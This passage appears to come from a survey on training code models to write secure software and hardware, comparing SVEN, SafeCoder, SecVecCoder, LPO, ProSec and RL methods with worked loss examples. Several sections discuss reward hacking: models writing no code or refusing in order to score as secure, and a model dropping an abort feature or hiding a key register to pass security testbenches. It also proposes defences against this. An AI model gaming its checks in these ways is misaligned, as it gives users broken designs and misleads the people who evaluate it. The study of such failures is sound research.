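The test had 68 prompts. With prefix tuning, the number of programs that compiled and had no detected flaws rose from 20 to 36 for StarCoder2-3B and from 19 to 43 for StarCoder2-7B. With prompt tuning, the number rose from 10 to 27 for CodeGen-6B. For CodeGen-16B, the largest of the four models, it rose only from 22 to 25 at best.

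Much of this improvement comes from the models writing C that compiles more often rather than from better security. StarCoder2-3B wrote 32 compilable programs before prefix tuning and 51 after, and the secure share of those programs rose only from 63% to 71%. For CodeGen-6B, the same share rose from 48% to 71%, a clearer gain in security. Chae and colleagues ran no functional tests, so some of these programs may be secure only because they do less than the prompt asked.

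### SVEN: a secure and an insecure prefix

*Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) had already introduced a method, SVEN, that also learns from the insecure versions. SVEN trains two prefixes for a frozen model, one that steers it towards secure code and one that steers it towards vulnerable code. Together with the prompt, the prefix influences every token the model writes. It acts much like an instruction, but it consists of numbers set by training instead of words chosen by a person. Each prefix adds about 0.1% to the model's parameter count. A user who wants secure code attaches only the secure prefix.

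SVEN compares the two programs in each pair and sets a mask $m_j$ to 1 for tokens in the changed parts and 0 elsewhere. Let $p_s$, $p_v$ and $p_0$ be the probabilities that the model gives with the secure prefix, with the vulnerable prefix and with no prefix, always taking the preceding tokens as given. For a secure program with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the loss has three parts:

$$L_{\mathrm{LM}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} m_j \log p_s(y_j)$$

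$$L_{\mathrm{CT}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} m_j \log \frac{p_s(y_j)}{p_s(y_j)+p_v(y_j)}$$

$$L_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} (1-m_j)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_s \,\|\, p_0\big)_j$$

For an insecure program, $p_s$ and $p_v$ swap places.

$L_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, restricted to the changed tokens. It teaches the secure prefix to produce the repair.

The contrastive term $L_{\mathrm{CT}}$ trains the model to make different predictions with the two prefixes. If `finish` has a probability of 0.6 with the secure prefix and 0.2 with the vulnerable one, the loss is −ln(0.6/0.8) = 0.29. The loss is the same if the probabilities are 0.006 and 0.002, although the model would then almost never write `finish` with either prefix. SVEN therefore still needs $L_{\mathrm{LM}}$ to raise the probability.

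$L_{\mathrm{KL}}$ keeps the model with the prefix close to the model without it on unchanged tokens, which should preserve the model's ability to write working programs. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, here at position $j$.

The training data came from public GitHub commits, which He and Vechev checked by hand because many supposed security fixes did not fix a vulnerability. An earlier dataset had labelled one commit as a security fix because its message contained words like "path" and "fix", although the commit only changed a directory name. They kept 803 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code in Python and C/C++, covering nine weaknesses, and trained on 90% of them.

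In tests on those nine weaknesses, the 2.7-billion-parameter version of CodeGen wrote secure code 59.1% of the time without a prefix, 92.3% with the secure prefix and 36.8% with the vulnerable one. He and Vechev tested whether the models' code worked on HumanEval, a separate set of short Python problems. First-attempt success fell from 14.0% to 11.7% with the secure prefix, a loss of about a sixth. With 100 attempts per problem, the difference almost disappeared. The smaller and larger versions of CodeGen and two other models showed similar patterns.

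He and Vechev also changed one part of the method at a time. When they removed the mask, so that every token counted as relevant to security, the prefixes controlled security less well than with any form of masking. Strengthening the contrastive term eventually reduced functional correctness, and strengthening the KL term reduced security. Training on 15,207 unchecked pairs from the same sources, about 19 times as many, worsened both security and functional correctness. This suggests that data quality matters more than quantity, at least for this method. Li and colleagues used one of the same sources, but without such checks, masks or insecure examples. Their gains were much smaller, though they used different models and tests.

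The gain is surprisingly large given that SVEN trained so few parameters on about 720 pairs. One explanation is that CodeGen could already write many of these protections and the prefix made it do so. But a prefix might also store a few specific fixes, and the test covered the same nine weaknesses as the training. Some of the effect carried over to weaknesses missing from the training data, but much less reliably. Security rose from 53.4% to 77.1% on four of them, but only from 49.1% to 57.3% on another 13.

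### SafeCoder: rewarding one version and penalising the other

SafeCoder, the method that He and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the model's own weights during instruction tuning, the stage at which a model learns to follow requests. It mixes vulnerability pairs with ordinary examples of requests and good replies. Each training step draws an example from the mixture. If it is an ordinary one, the usual fine-tuning loss applies. If it is a pair, with description $x$, secure reply $s$ and insecure reply $v$, the loss is

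$$L = -\sum_{j} m^{s}_j \log p_\theta(s_j \mid x, s_{<j}) \;-\; \sum_{j} m^{v}_j \log\big(1 - p_\theta(v_j \mid x, v_{<j})\big)$$

where $s_{<j}$ and $v_{<j}$ are the tokens before position $j$, and the masks $m^s$ and $m^v$ are 1 only for tokens that differ between the two replies. The first sum is a masked likelihood loss, which is large when the model finds the secure tokens improbable. The second is a masked unlikelihood loss, which is large when it finds the insecure tokens probable.

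In the key register, suppose the masks mark `finish` in the secure version and `load` in the leaky one. When `load` has a probability of 0.8, its loss is −ln(1 − 0.8) = 1.61. At 0.2, its loss is only −ln(1 − 0.2) = 0.22. If the probability of `finish` rises from 0.1 to 0.7 at the same time, its loss falls from 2.30 to 0.36, so the total loss at this fork falls from 3.91 to 0.58. The penalty depends on context, so it applies to `load` directly after the reset branch but not to the later `load` in the secure version, which comes after the point where the key can be cleared.

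As the earlier example showed, the likelihood loss already pushes down the score from which the model computes the probability of `load`. The unlikelihood loss has the same gradient with respect to that score, so adding it doubles the push. If the insecure version has more marked tokens after the fork, only the unlikelihood loss acts on them, because the context that precedes them doesn't occur in the secure version.

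To collect pairs without checking each one by hand, He and colleagues searched 145 million GitHub commits and narrowed them to 150,000 using keywords and limits on the size of the change. They then ran CodeQL on the code before and after each commit and kept the commits that removed every instance of a weakness. CodeQL could analyse about 25,000 projects and confirmed 1,211 fixes. After balancing and cleaning, 465 pairs remained, covering 23 weaknesses in six languages. Adding SVEN's 803 pairs brought the total to 1,268, covering 25 weaknesses.

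For each new pair, GPT-4 wrote a short description of what both versions do, under instructions not to mention security. The model being trained therefore learns to write secure code in response to an ordinary request. He et al. also repeated examples of rare combinations of weakness and language so that each combination appeared at least 20 or 40 times.

They tested six models on 60 security tasks. This table compares SafeCoder with the same instruction tuning without the vulnerability pairs:

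| Model | Secure, ordinary tuning | Secure, SafeCoder | HumanEval, ordinary tuning | HumanEval, SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 62.9% | 92.1% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
| StarCoder-3B | 68.3% | 93.0% | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 66.6% | 91.2% | 36.8% | 35.9% |
| Phi-2-2.7B | 69.9% | 90.9% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| Llama2-7B | 59.2% | 89.2% | 13.3% | 11.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 89.6% | 35.2% | 33.7% |

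Security rose by 21 to 30 points. HumanEval scores fell by about one to three points for every model, and results on a second set of programming problems were mixed. He and colleagues describe the loss as negligible, and it is small next to the security gain. But as with SVEN, they measured function and security on different tasks, so the scores don't show how often a single program was both correct and secure.

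In SafeCoder's ablations, removing the unlikelihood loss lowered the share of secure code from 92.1% to 87.0% for StarCoder-1B, so learning from the secure tokens alone gave that model most of the benefit. For Phi-2, the share fell from 90.9% to 79.0%, a loss of more than half of SafeCoder's improvement. Removing the masks left both models at about 80%. Without masks, the likelihood loss rewards code that the vulnerable and repaired versions share, while the unlikelihood loss penalises it, which weakens the signal about how the versions differ.

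Leaving out the 465 new pairs caused the biggest loss. StarCoder-1B fell to 74.1% and Phi-2 to 69.2%, mainly because they did badly on weaknesses that SVEN's data did not cover. On other tasks, with weaknesses that neither dataset covered, only one of four models clearly improved with SafeCoder. A hardware training set therefore probably needs examples of every weakness that matters.

He and colleagues also adapted SVEN to update the whole model and retrained it on SafeCoder's data. They tried different weights for SVEN's KL term, but greater security always came with less functional code, whereas SafeCoder did well on both. They attribute this to SafeCoder's mixture of data, in which ordinary examples teach the model to write useful code, whereas SVEN's KL term only keeps the model close to its earlier behavior.

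CodeQL both selected the experiment's new training pairs and judged the results, so a model could learn to write code that satisfies CodeQL without being secure in other respects. Later researchers have tested SVEN and SafeCoder independently with stricter checks, and those tests matter more than the original scores.

The scores are also dated, because they come from models of at most 7 billion parameters, which newer models have long since surpassed. When He and colleagues added a general security reminder to the prompts of four models of that time, security rose by only 2 to 5 points. In the 2026 hardware tests by Yang and colleagues, asking for a security analysis raised it by 31 points. SafeCoder's gain of 21 to 30 points was therefore much larger than the gain from prompting in 2024, but today a sentence in the prompt might improve security at least as much.

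### When the flaw is a missing line

SafeCoder's mask marks the tokens that a text comparison finds in one version and not the other. It would not mark `load` in the leaky version, although the key-register example assumed it would. Apart from the comments, the leaky register contains nothing that the secure one lacks, so its mask would be all zeros and its unlikelihood loss would be zero. The model would learn only from the secure tokens.

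This doesn't happen when a fix replaces something. In one of SafeCoder's examples, the fix changes the size of an encryption key from 1024 to 2048 bits, so the comparison marks the old number in the insecure version and the new one in the secure version.

He and Vechev noticed a related problem with SVEN. In one of their pairs, the fix wraps a piece of web content in a function that removes malicious scripts. A character-by-character comparison finds only additions, so it marks nothing in the insecure program. They therefore compared insecure programs line by line, which marks the whole old line. This helps only when a fix alters an existing line, and the key-register fix only inserts new ones. SVEN's contrastive term could still teach the vulnerable prefix to avoid the clearing code, but the leaky program itself would add nothing to the two terms that control security.

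Missing protections are common in generated hardware, so a hardware developer who copied these methods unchanged could lose much of the benefit of the insecure examples. The developer could instead mark the first token where the insecure version differs from the secure one, even if the same token appears later in both. For the key register, that token is `load`, and the loss then works as in the example. None of the five software studies tested this remedy.

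### Adding one weight change and subtracting another

Wang and colleagues' 2026 method, SecVecCoder, uses the insecure versions in a different way. It first fine-tunes two copies of a model, one to prefer secure code and one to prefer vulnerable code. Subtracting the original weights $W_{\mathrm{base}}$ from those of each copy gives two task vectors, $\tau_{\mathrm{sec}}$ and $\tau_{\mathrm{insec}}$, which record how the weights changed. The final model is

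$$W = W_{\mathrm{base}} + \tau_{\mathrm{sec}} - \theta\,\tau_{\mathrm{insec}}$$

where the number $\theta$ sets how strongly to move away from the vulnerable copy. Wang and colleagues used $\theta = 1.5$. Changing $\theta$ takes only arithmetic, so a developer can try several strengths without training again. The final model is no slower than the original, because it has the same structure and only its weights differ.

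This works only if the two vectors point in different directions. Cosine similarity measures this on a scale from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). With plain fine-tuning, the similarity was between 0.33 and 0.77, so subtracting one vector would have removed much of what the other added. SafeCoder's losses lowered it to between 0.16 and 0.58. Wang and colleagues therefore used a preference method, which trains on a direct comparison of the two versions. This gave similarities between −0.73 and 0.03, meaning the vectors were close to opposite for some models and roughly at right angles for others.

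They trained on SVEN's 803 pairs and tested six models on 17 tasks covering the same nine weaknesses, with 100 attempts at each. Unlike the earlier studies, they ran functional tests on the same programs that they checked for security. These shares passed both:

| Model | Original | Add secure vector | Subtract insecure vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 66.5% | 70.1% | 77.4% | 90.4% |
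| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 60.0% | 80.2% | 77.9% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 57.6% | 63.1% | 65.6% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 66.1% | 64.0% | 63.3% | 68.2% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 61.2% | 65.2% | 74.5% | 74.8% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 58.2% | 64.2% | 66.8% | 70.6% |

Using both vectors gave the best result for every model, which is further evidence that models learn something from insecure examples that they don't learn from secure ones. The gain ranged from 36 points for the larger Qwen model to 2 for the larger DeepSeek model. On that DeepSeek model, SafeCoder (79.3%) and SVEN (75.5%) both did much better than SecVecCoder, but on the other five models SecVecCoder beat all the earlier methods in the comparison. Wang and colleagues suspect that a larger $\theta$ would help the DeepSeek model, but they also found that too large a $\theta$ can make programs stop working.

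On four weaknesses absent from its training data, SecVecCoder raised the share of programs that were correct and secure by 2 to 39 percentage points. This is more encouraging than SafeCoder's original result, but it is based on only 12 tasks. The main results may also be slightly inflated, because Wang and colleagues appear to have chosen $\theta = 1.5$ using scores on the same 17 tasks that they report.

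A small laboratory could run the training, which took 0.7 to 1.8 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with 7 to 17 hours for SafeCoder. Wang and colleagues tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters. A hardware version would need several hundred pairs of vulnerable and repaired Verilog examples.

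## What do preference and reinforcement learning add?

Supervised training teaches a model to imitate a fixed set of answers. Preference optimisation gives it two answers to the same request and trains it to rank one above the other. This suits vulnerability pairs, since each pair contains a better and a worse answer. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The score can come from a test that runs the code, so a developer could give a high score to a hardware design that withstands an attack, even if it doesn't resemble a known repair.

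### Direct preference optimisation

The most common preference method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts with two copies of a model, trains one and keeps the other frozen as a reference. For a request $x$ with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

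where $p_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability under the frozen copy, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each logarithm is a log-ratio. It is positive if training has made that answer more probable and negative if training has made it less probable. The number $\beta$, often 0.1, sets how far the model may move from the frozen copy.

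In the key register example, the two copies of the model are identical at the start, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −ln σ(0) = 0.693. If training raises the log-ratio of the secure version to +0.5, making it about 1.65 times as probable as before, and lowers that of the leaky version to −0.5, making it about 0.61 times as probable, the loss falls to −ln σ(0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5)) = −ln σ(0.1) = 0.644.

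The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Values of −1 and −2 also give 0.644, even though both versions have become less probable and the model produces other outputs more often. Those outputs may not work, so developers often add a term that protects ordinary coding ability.

DPO has another weakness when two long designs differ in only a few tokens. The log-probability of a design is a sum over its tokens. The terms before the first difference cancel because the tokens and their context are the same. Most of the later tokens are also the same, but they follow different code, so the model gives them slightly different probabilities. In a module of 1,000 tokens, hundreds of these small differences enter the comparison along with the few tokens that clear the key. Training can then lower the loss partly by adjusting the probabilities of tokens that have nothing to do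 with security.

### DiSCo and localised preference optimisation

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) introduced DiSCo, a set of Python training pairs written by a stronger model, and a training method that concentrates the loss on the tokens that differ within each pair.

To build DiSCo, the researchers collected 534 descriptions of security issues from MITRE's CWE site and the documentation of the static analysers CodeQL and Bandit. They also listed 75 Python libraries that programmers often use insecurely, and combined the issues and libraries into 10,000 prompts for GPT-4o. Each prompt asked for a vulnerable program of 20 to 50 lines, a repaired version with as few changes as possible, a reason for each, and a short instruction that could lead to either version without mentioning the flaw.

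The analysers still found security issues in 37.4% of the programs GPT-4o had repaired. The researchers sent the warnings back to GPT-4o for revision, which lowered the share to 12.7%. Three rounds lowered it to 9.4%, but the code became over-engineered, and a model trained on it scored worse on both security and function. They therefore used one round. The final set has 9,987 pairs covering 431 CWE entries, compared with the 25 weaknesses in SafeCoder's data.

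Training has two stages. The model first learns by ordinary fine-tuning to write a short piece of security reasoning and then the secure program. Localised preference optimisation (LPO) follows. It builds on SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no frozen copy and compares average log-probabilities per token. With masks $m^+$ and $m^-$ that are 1 only for tokens unique to one version, LPO computes

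$$\Delta = \frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\sum_j m^+_j \ln p_\theta(y^+_j) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\sum_j m^-_j \ln p_\theta(y^-_j)$$

$$L_{\mathrm{LPO}} = -\ln\sigma(\Delta - \gamma) - \alpha \sum_j (1-m^+_j)\ln p_\theta(y^+_j)$$

where $|y|$ is the length of an answer and each probability takes the request and the earlier tokens as given. The first part of the loss asks for a lead of about $\gamma$ for the secure version, and the whole lead has to come from the tokens that differ. The second part is ordinary imitation of the rest of the secure answer, which keeps the model writing coherent code.

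The table gives the share of programs with at least one detected flaw on SecurityEval, a set of 121 prompts that invite particular weaknesses, and the share of problems solved on the first attempt on the Python part of HumanEvalX.

| Model | Flawed, original | Flawed, fine-tuned | Flawed, DPO | Flawed, LPO | Solved, original | Solved, fine-tuned | Solved, LPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2-2.7B | 56.0% | 29.3% | 27.5% | 20.9% | 47.0% | 50.5% | 51.3% |
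| CodeLlama-7B | 55.6% | 31.1% | 29.9% | 15.6% | 30.4% | 36.5% | 37.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.6% | 27.4% | 27.8% | 14.7% | 27.4% | 37.1% | 28.7% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 56.3% | 31.6% | 31.8% | 11.4% | 33.2% | 38.2% | 38.9% |

Fine-tuning on DiSCo alone removed nearly half of the flawed programs. Plain DPO on the same pairs added almost no further improvement, while LPO lowered the flawed share by another 8 to 20 percentage points. Without the masks, StarCoder2's flawed share went back up to 32.0%, so the masks account for nearly all of LPO's advantage on that model.

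The effect on whether the code works is less clear. LPO erased most of Mistral's gain from fine-tuning on HumanEvalX, and on a second set of problems all four models solved slightly fewer after LPO than after fine-tuning alone. Without the imitation term, the share of StarCoder2's code that was flawed fell to 8.0%, but the model solved only 27.4% of HumanEvalX problems. The researchers found that models trained without this term tend to write incoherent code that does not parse, which an analyser may classify as secure.

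As with SafeCoder, the same tools shaped the training data and evaluated the results. The share of flawed programs also excludes any that fail to parse.

For hardware, LPO has the same problem with missing lines as SafeCoder. For the leaky key register, $m^-$ is all zeros, so $\Delta$ can never rise above zero and the model only learns to imitate the code that clears the key. DPO needs no mask, so it lowers the probability of `load` at the point where the two versions diverge. LPO would need the same fix as SafeCoder, a mask that includes that token.

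### ProSec: pairs from the model's own mistakes

GPT-4o generated the mistakes in DiSCo, and the model being trained may make different ones. *ProSec* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024) collected mistakes from the model being trained. This is close to adversarial training in the sense of searching for requests on which a particular model fails.

Ordinary requests rarely expose such failures; only about 0.7% of those in a standard instruction set led to flagged code. Xu and colleagues therefore had Claude 3.5 Haiku combine ordinary programming requests with situations where a given CWE weakness tends to matter. For cross-site scripting, for example, the task must involve a web page that displays what users type. They generated 10,000 requests for each weakness, grouped similar ones and kept a varied set of 2,000, for about five dollars per weakness.

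The model under training then answered each request several times, and a static analyser flagged the insecure answers. Xu and colleagues showed the model its own flawed code with the analyser's finding, asked for a repair, and kept only repairs that passed the analyser. Each flawed answer and its repair became a pair for SimPO. Models could often fix a flaw they had just written once it was pointed out. This matches the hardware results in which a reminder led the model to use knowledge it had not applied.

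Training on these pairs alone teaches a model to overuse the repairs. If a function that removes dangerous characters appears only in preferred answers, the model may start to call it in programs that just print text. Xu and colleagues added a second kind of pair, in which the request is ordinary, the model's normal answer is preferred, and the security repair is rejected. The hardware equivalent would teach a model to clear a key after use but not to clear a result register before the next circuit has read it.

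Training on ProSec's data lowered the share of vulnerable code on 694 test prompts from 50.6% to 33.5% for Phi-3-mini and from 52.0% to 26.0% for CodeLlama-7B. Training the same models on SafeCoder's data lowered it only to 44.7% and 40.3%. ProSec's data set is about seven times larger, but a random subset the size of SafeCoder's still gave better security in a smaller test. Scores on two sets of ordinary programming problems rose slightly.

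The balance between security pairs and ordinary pairs strongly affected both security and general coding ability. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues kept all the security pairs and varied the share of ordinary pairs. With 70% of the ordinary pairs, 25.6% of the model's code was vulnerable and it solved 45.1% of ordinary problems. With 10%, only 5.9% of the code was vulnerable, but the model solved just 15.3% of ordinary problems. The second model would look far better if only security were measured.

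A user can also get similar security without training. When the untrained Phi-3-mini revised its code in response to the analyser's warnings, the share of vulnerable code fell to 26.3% after up to five rounds and to 19.4% after ten. ProSec's share in the same test was 25.0%. Its advantage there is speed, because it needs no analyser or extra rounds to generate code.

ProSec also collects the model's failures only once, before training. As the model improves, it makes fewer of those mistakes and perhaps some new ones that the pairs don't include. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because every answer it scores comes from the current model.

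### PurpCode: rewarding secure answers

In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) trained models this way for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, in which five university teams attacked coding models that five other teams had built. Their team, from the University of Illinois, won among the defenders.

The team first gathered about 92,000 code samples, most of them from existing vulnerability data sets. Amazon's static analyser CodeGuru confirmed flaws in only 7,288 of them, covering 90 CWE entries. DeepSeek-R1 turned these into 69,000 requests likely to produce similar flaws. Some requests described only what the program should do, while others supplied code whose natural continuation would be insecure. The team also collected requests for help with attacks and disguised versions of many prompts.

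In the first stage, called rule learning, the model answered requests with the relevant security rules in its prompt. Liu and colleagues kept the answers that passed automatic checks and fine-tuned the model on them, replacing the detailed rules with a short general reminder. This is similar to generating secure code with a hint and then removing the hint before training. They report that RL without this stage was ineffective in a preliminary experiment because the original model's security reasoning was not good enough to build on.

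In the RL stage, the model writes a group of answers to each request, and each answer gets a reward $r_i$. The algorithm, called GRPO, then computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

and makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative $A_i$ less probable. For security requests, secure code earned 1 and insecure code 0. Liu and colleagues had found that models learn to exploit such a rule by writing no code at all. They therefore gave an answer without code 0.8, which is less than secure code earns but still rewards the refusal of malicious requests.

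If four answers earn rewards of 1, 1, 0.8 and 0, the mean is 0.7 and the values of $A_i$ are about 0.73, 0.73, 0.24 and −1.70. The refusal, which earns 0.8, still becomes more probable because its $A_i$ is positive. On average, refusing earns a higher reward than writing code unless the model's code is secure more than 80% of the time. This would be a serious problem in hardware, because the models in SecRTL-Gen fell far short of that rate with a plain prompt. PurpCode balances this with other training requests, including 46,000 programming problems in which the code has to pass tests and 11,000 security questions that the model should answer.

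This table compares methods applied to the same 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5:

| Test | Original | SafeCoder | ProSec | Rule learning | Rule learning and RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLMSec: secure | 39.6% | 97.9% | 52.1% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
| Contest attacks: secure | 47.9% | 67.9% | 58.0% | 59.1% | 79.3% |
| XSCode: answered securely | 83.9% | 51.1% | 96.3% | 84.7% | 97.3% |
| HumanEval+: works | 79.9% | 48.8% | 82.3% | 81.1% | 82.4% |
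| CWEval: secure and works | 48.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |

RL made a large difference on CodeLMSec, which uses CodeQL, and on conversations that the contest's attackers wrote to defeat PurpCode. The XSCode row shows that RL did not make the model refuse more harmless requests. Liu and colleagues conclude that SafeCoder's high security scores in this comparison came largely from refusals.

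On CWEval, the only test in the table that checks function and security on the same program, RL added nothing to rule learning. All five CWEval scores are multiples of four, which suggests the test has only 25 tasks, so the model may have solved just one more task after the full training than before it. A test that small can't show that RL failed. But scores rose 59 points on a check for insecure patterns and only 4 points on CWEval's check for secure, working programs, which is a reason to be careful with the 59-point gain.

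### Later reward designs

CodeGuru covers a limited list of Python patterns, and CodeQL is slow and often needs code that compiles. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) replaces the analyser with a second language model. This 8-billion-parameter reward model was trained on labelled vulnerabilities and GPT-4.1's explanations of them. While the code model trains, the reward model receives each program with the CWE entry that the request was likely to trigger, and predicts whether the program contains that weakness.

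Secure code earns a reward of 2 and insecure code earns 0. Since most of the 24,000 requests have no functional tests, Wu and colleagues compare each answer with what the model wrote before training. A program earns 1 if it is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original, and −2 if it is less than half as long or more than 50% longer. An empty file therefore earns 2 for having no flaws but loses 2 for its length. A further reward measures how similar the two programs are in structure.

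The resulting models scored about 10% higher on a combined measure of security and function, while earlier training methods lowered the score by 14–54%. But the reward model that Wu and colleagues rely on is imperfect. On four benchmarks, about four in ten of its warnings were false on average, and it missed about a fifth of the real flaws. Length and structure are also weak evidence that a program works, because changing a single condition can disable a feature with little effect on either.

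Training a model against an opponent that changes during training is rarer. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained code-review models this way, and on unfamiliar applications the reviewer scored 5.5 points higher than one trained by supervised fine-tuning. However, these models find flaws in code and do not write it.

### Verilog training has rewarded function

Developers of Verilog models already use the same methods. *Insights from Verification* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) builds DPO pairs from testbench results. Its system, VeriPrefer, first learns to write Verilog from 86,672 examples. GPT-4o then writes testbenches for longer designs, and a simulator measures how much of each design the testbenches exercise. This process yields 6,704 usable testbenches.

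The fine-tuned model writes two versions of each design. If both compile and one passes more test cases, that version becomes the preferred answer. This produced only about 1,800 to 2,300 pairs per model. DPO on these pairs raised the share of working designs by 0.3 to 4.0 percentage points across six models on two standard benchmarks, VerilogEval-Human and RTLLM v1.1. The gains are small, but the models trained on few pairs and had already been extensively fine-tuned.

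Wang and colleagues also tried PPO, an RL method, and used the share of passed test cases directly as the reward. On a later version of RTLLM, the PPO model scored 49.3%, compared with 49.8% for the fine-tuned model and 52.4% for DPO. They suspect reward hacking, meaning the model found ways to pass more test cases without writing better designs, but they don't demonstrate it.

Other work has improved the training signal for functional correctness. *VeriReason* (2025) uses GRPO with testbenches, and *EARL* (2025) rewards valid syntax, the right interface and functional equivalence to a reference. *QiMeng-SALV* (2025) gives the model more detailed feedback than a single result for a whole module. *TB or Not TB* (2025) uses a form of DPO to train a model to write test inputs that exercise more of a design. None of these methods rewards security, and no known published Verilog training does.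 Functional rewards alone would not teach a model to clear the key.

### A security testbench as the reward

The security testbenches in SecRTL-Gen supply the main missing part. Yang and colleagues run them in ordinary simulators such as Icarus Verilog, and a training program could do the same for every design a model writes.

Training then has to combine the functional and security verdicts into one reward. *SecureCodeRL* (2026), a small Python experiment, set the reward to 0.6 times the functional score plus 0.4 times the security score. With that formula, a key module that does nothing would get 0.4 because it leaks nothing, and one that works but leaks would get 0.6. In the experiment, Bandit found no flaws in any program, so the security score was always at its maximum and gave the models nothing to learn from.

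A stricter rule gives 1 to a design that passes both testbenches and 0 to everything else, so a broken module earns no reward even if it is secure. But GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose rewards are all equal, and in SecRTL-Gen, DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed both testbenches only 8.4% of the time with a plain prompt. If its attempts were independent, about half the groups of eight would contain no success. The real share would probably be higher, because models tend to leave out the same protection every time. Fine-tuning first on answers written with a security reminder, as PurpCode does, would help. With the self-analysis prompt, the same model passed 45% of the time, and by the same calculation fewer than one group in a hundred would contain no success.

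DPO would need a similar rule. If a developer ranked designs by the total number of functional and security test cases they passed, a leaky design that passed many functional cases could rank above a secure one with a minor bug. Comparing only working designs would make the preference depend on security.

The model could still game the tests. Suppose the security test for the encryption module cancels a request, waits until the module is idle, and checks that `key_reg` is zero. The model could remove the `abort` feature, so that the module ignores the cancellation, finishes the calculation, clears the key as usual and passes. If no functional test cancels a request, the module passes those too and the model earns the full reward, although the user can no longer stop an encryption. The model could also make the bus return zero for `key_reg` while the key stays in the register, where a debug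 port might still expose it.

Such shortcuts are a known problem in software. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) notes that models can exploit rewards based on unit tests unless developers build in safeguards, and lists hard-coded test answers among the tricks that earlier studies examined. For the encryption module, the functional tests would have to use every feature that the security tests depend on, including `abort`. VeriReason checks each testbench against designs known to be good or bad before using it. A security version could include bad designs that have a feature removed or a register hidden, and reject any testbench that lets them pass.

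The tests' expected results also need to come from something other than the existing design. VeriPrefer corrects its testbenches until the original Verilog passes them. If that Verilog were the leaky key register and a test expected zero after `done`, the correction step would change the expected value to the key, and training would penalise designs that clear the register. *CHARGE* (2026), a method for writing formal security checks, tries to avoid this by starting from the CWE entry. For CWE-226, it prompts a language model to state when the design should clear each sensitive register and to use the unverified code only as context. Even so, a bug in that code sometimes ended up in the expected behaviour.

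## Do the gains survive unseen weaknesses, altered prompts and stricter tests?

In their original tests, these training methods looked very effective. With SVEN, for example, He and Vechev raised one model's share of secure code from 59% to 92%. Such figures can mislead in three ways. A static analyser may miss flaws that its rules don't describe. Training may replace insecure code with code that doesn't work, which an analyser will often accept. And if the test covers the same weaknesses as the training data, a high score may only mean that the model has learned those particular fixes.

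An invented example shows how much broken code can hide. Suppose that after training, 90% of a model's programs are secure and 50% work. If both figures describe the same programs, between 40% and 50% are secure and also work. The share can't exceed 50%, because no more than that work at all. It can't fall below 40%, because only 10% of the programs are insecure, and at worst all of those are among the working ones. In general, if a share $s$ of programs is secure and a share $f$ works, the share $b$ that does both satisfies

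$$\max(0,\ s+f-1)\ \le\ b\ \le\ \min(s,f)$$

Now suppose that before training, 60% of the programs were secure and 70% worked, so between 30% and 60% were both secure and working. Training could then have raised or lowered that share by as much as 20 points. Even these limits don't apply to the original SVEN and SafeCoder scores, because security and correctness were measured on separate sets of tasks.

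### Scoring both on the same program

*Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced CodeGuard+ to close this gap, with 91 prompts in C, C++ and Python covering 34 CWE entries. Most earlier security prompts were too vague for functional tests, so Fu and colleagues made them more precise. For example, they changed an instruction to "unsubscribe" an email address into one to delete the address from a database. A program succeeds only if it passes the unit tests and neither CodeQL nor Sonar, another static analyser, finds a flaw.

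They tested the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen model with and without SVEN's secure prefix:

| Measure | Original model | With SVEN |
|---|---|---|
| Secure, whether or not it works | 53.7% | 71.9% |
| Works | 49.9% | 43.0% |
| Secure and works | 26.1% | 29.1% |

SVEN raised the share of secure programs by 18 points, but raised the share that were both secure and working by only 3. On some tasks, it wrote fewer secure, working programs than the original model. When the prompt asked for a web page that greets a user by name, all of SVEN's programs were secure, compared with 23% of the original model's, but only 4% were both secure and working, compared with 18%. For the unsubscribe task, SVEN wrote a database query that was just `SELECT ?`. The question mark is a placeholder that keeps an attacker's text from running as a command, so the query includes the standard protection but deletes nothing.

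Fu and colleagues also tried a method that required no training. They wrote a phrase that each secure program should contain, such as a check on an array index, and made the model search for an answer that included it. This raised the original CodeGen's joint score to 51.3%, while SVEN reached 36.3% with a similar search. As with the CWE prompt for hardware, though, someone had to work out beforehand which protection the task needed.

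### Running the attack

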